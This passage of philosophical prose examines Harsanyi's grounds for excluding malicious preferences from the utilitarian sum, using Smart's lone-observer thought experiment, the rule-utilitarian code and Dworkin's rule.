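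Harsanyi replies that utilitarians have a reason to care about other people's preferences only because they feel goodwill and sympathy toward those people. Goodwill toward one person, however strong, can't oblige a utilitarian to help that person hurt someone else out of malice. He adds that a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of their personality does not, and has no claim to be considered.

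This answer is better than appealing to a list of vices, because it bases the exclusion on the same attitude that gave utilitarians a reason to count preferences. But goodwill toward the onlookers would normally include being glad when they enjoy themselves. A person of goodwill might feel torn, or decide that the victim's pain matters more, but neither response would give the enjoyment a weight of exactly zero.

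The philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagined a universe whose only inhabitant is delighted by the false belief that other people exist and are in torment. Smart thought this universe better than one whose only inhabitant had the same belief and grieved over it. A person of goodwill could agree, since nobody is being hurt, but would then be giving weight to a malicious pleasure. So while goodwill explains why we shouldn't help the onlookers get what they want, it doesn't so clearly explain why their pleasure would be worthless if it harmed nobody.

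Harsanyi can't appeal to the norms of morality, either. He defines them by a rule-utilitarian code, the set of rules that would maximize the social sum if people followed it. Working out that code requires first deciding which preferences go into the sum. So the exclusion has to rest on goodwill, which a person may lack. The callous agent has very little of it, and so has little reason to add up other people's preferences at all, with or without the malicious ones. Harsanyi seems to have accepted this, since he titled a 1958 paper *Ethics in Terms of Hypothetical Imperatives*.

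He also doesn't claim that the preferences he excludes are irrational. A sadistic wish may be one of a person's informed preferences, and the onlooker who holds it may satisfy every axiom and know exactly what the victim feels. Dworkin's rule shows even more clearly that an excluded preference need not be irrational, because it also leaves out the wish that a neighbour's sick child recover.
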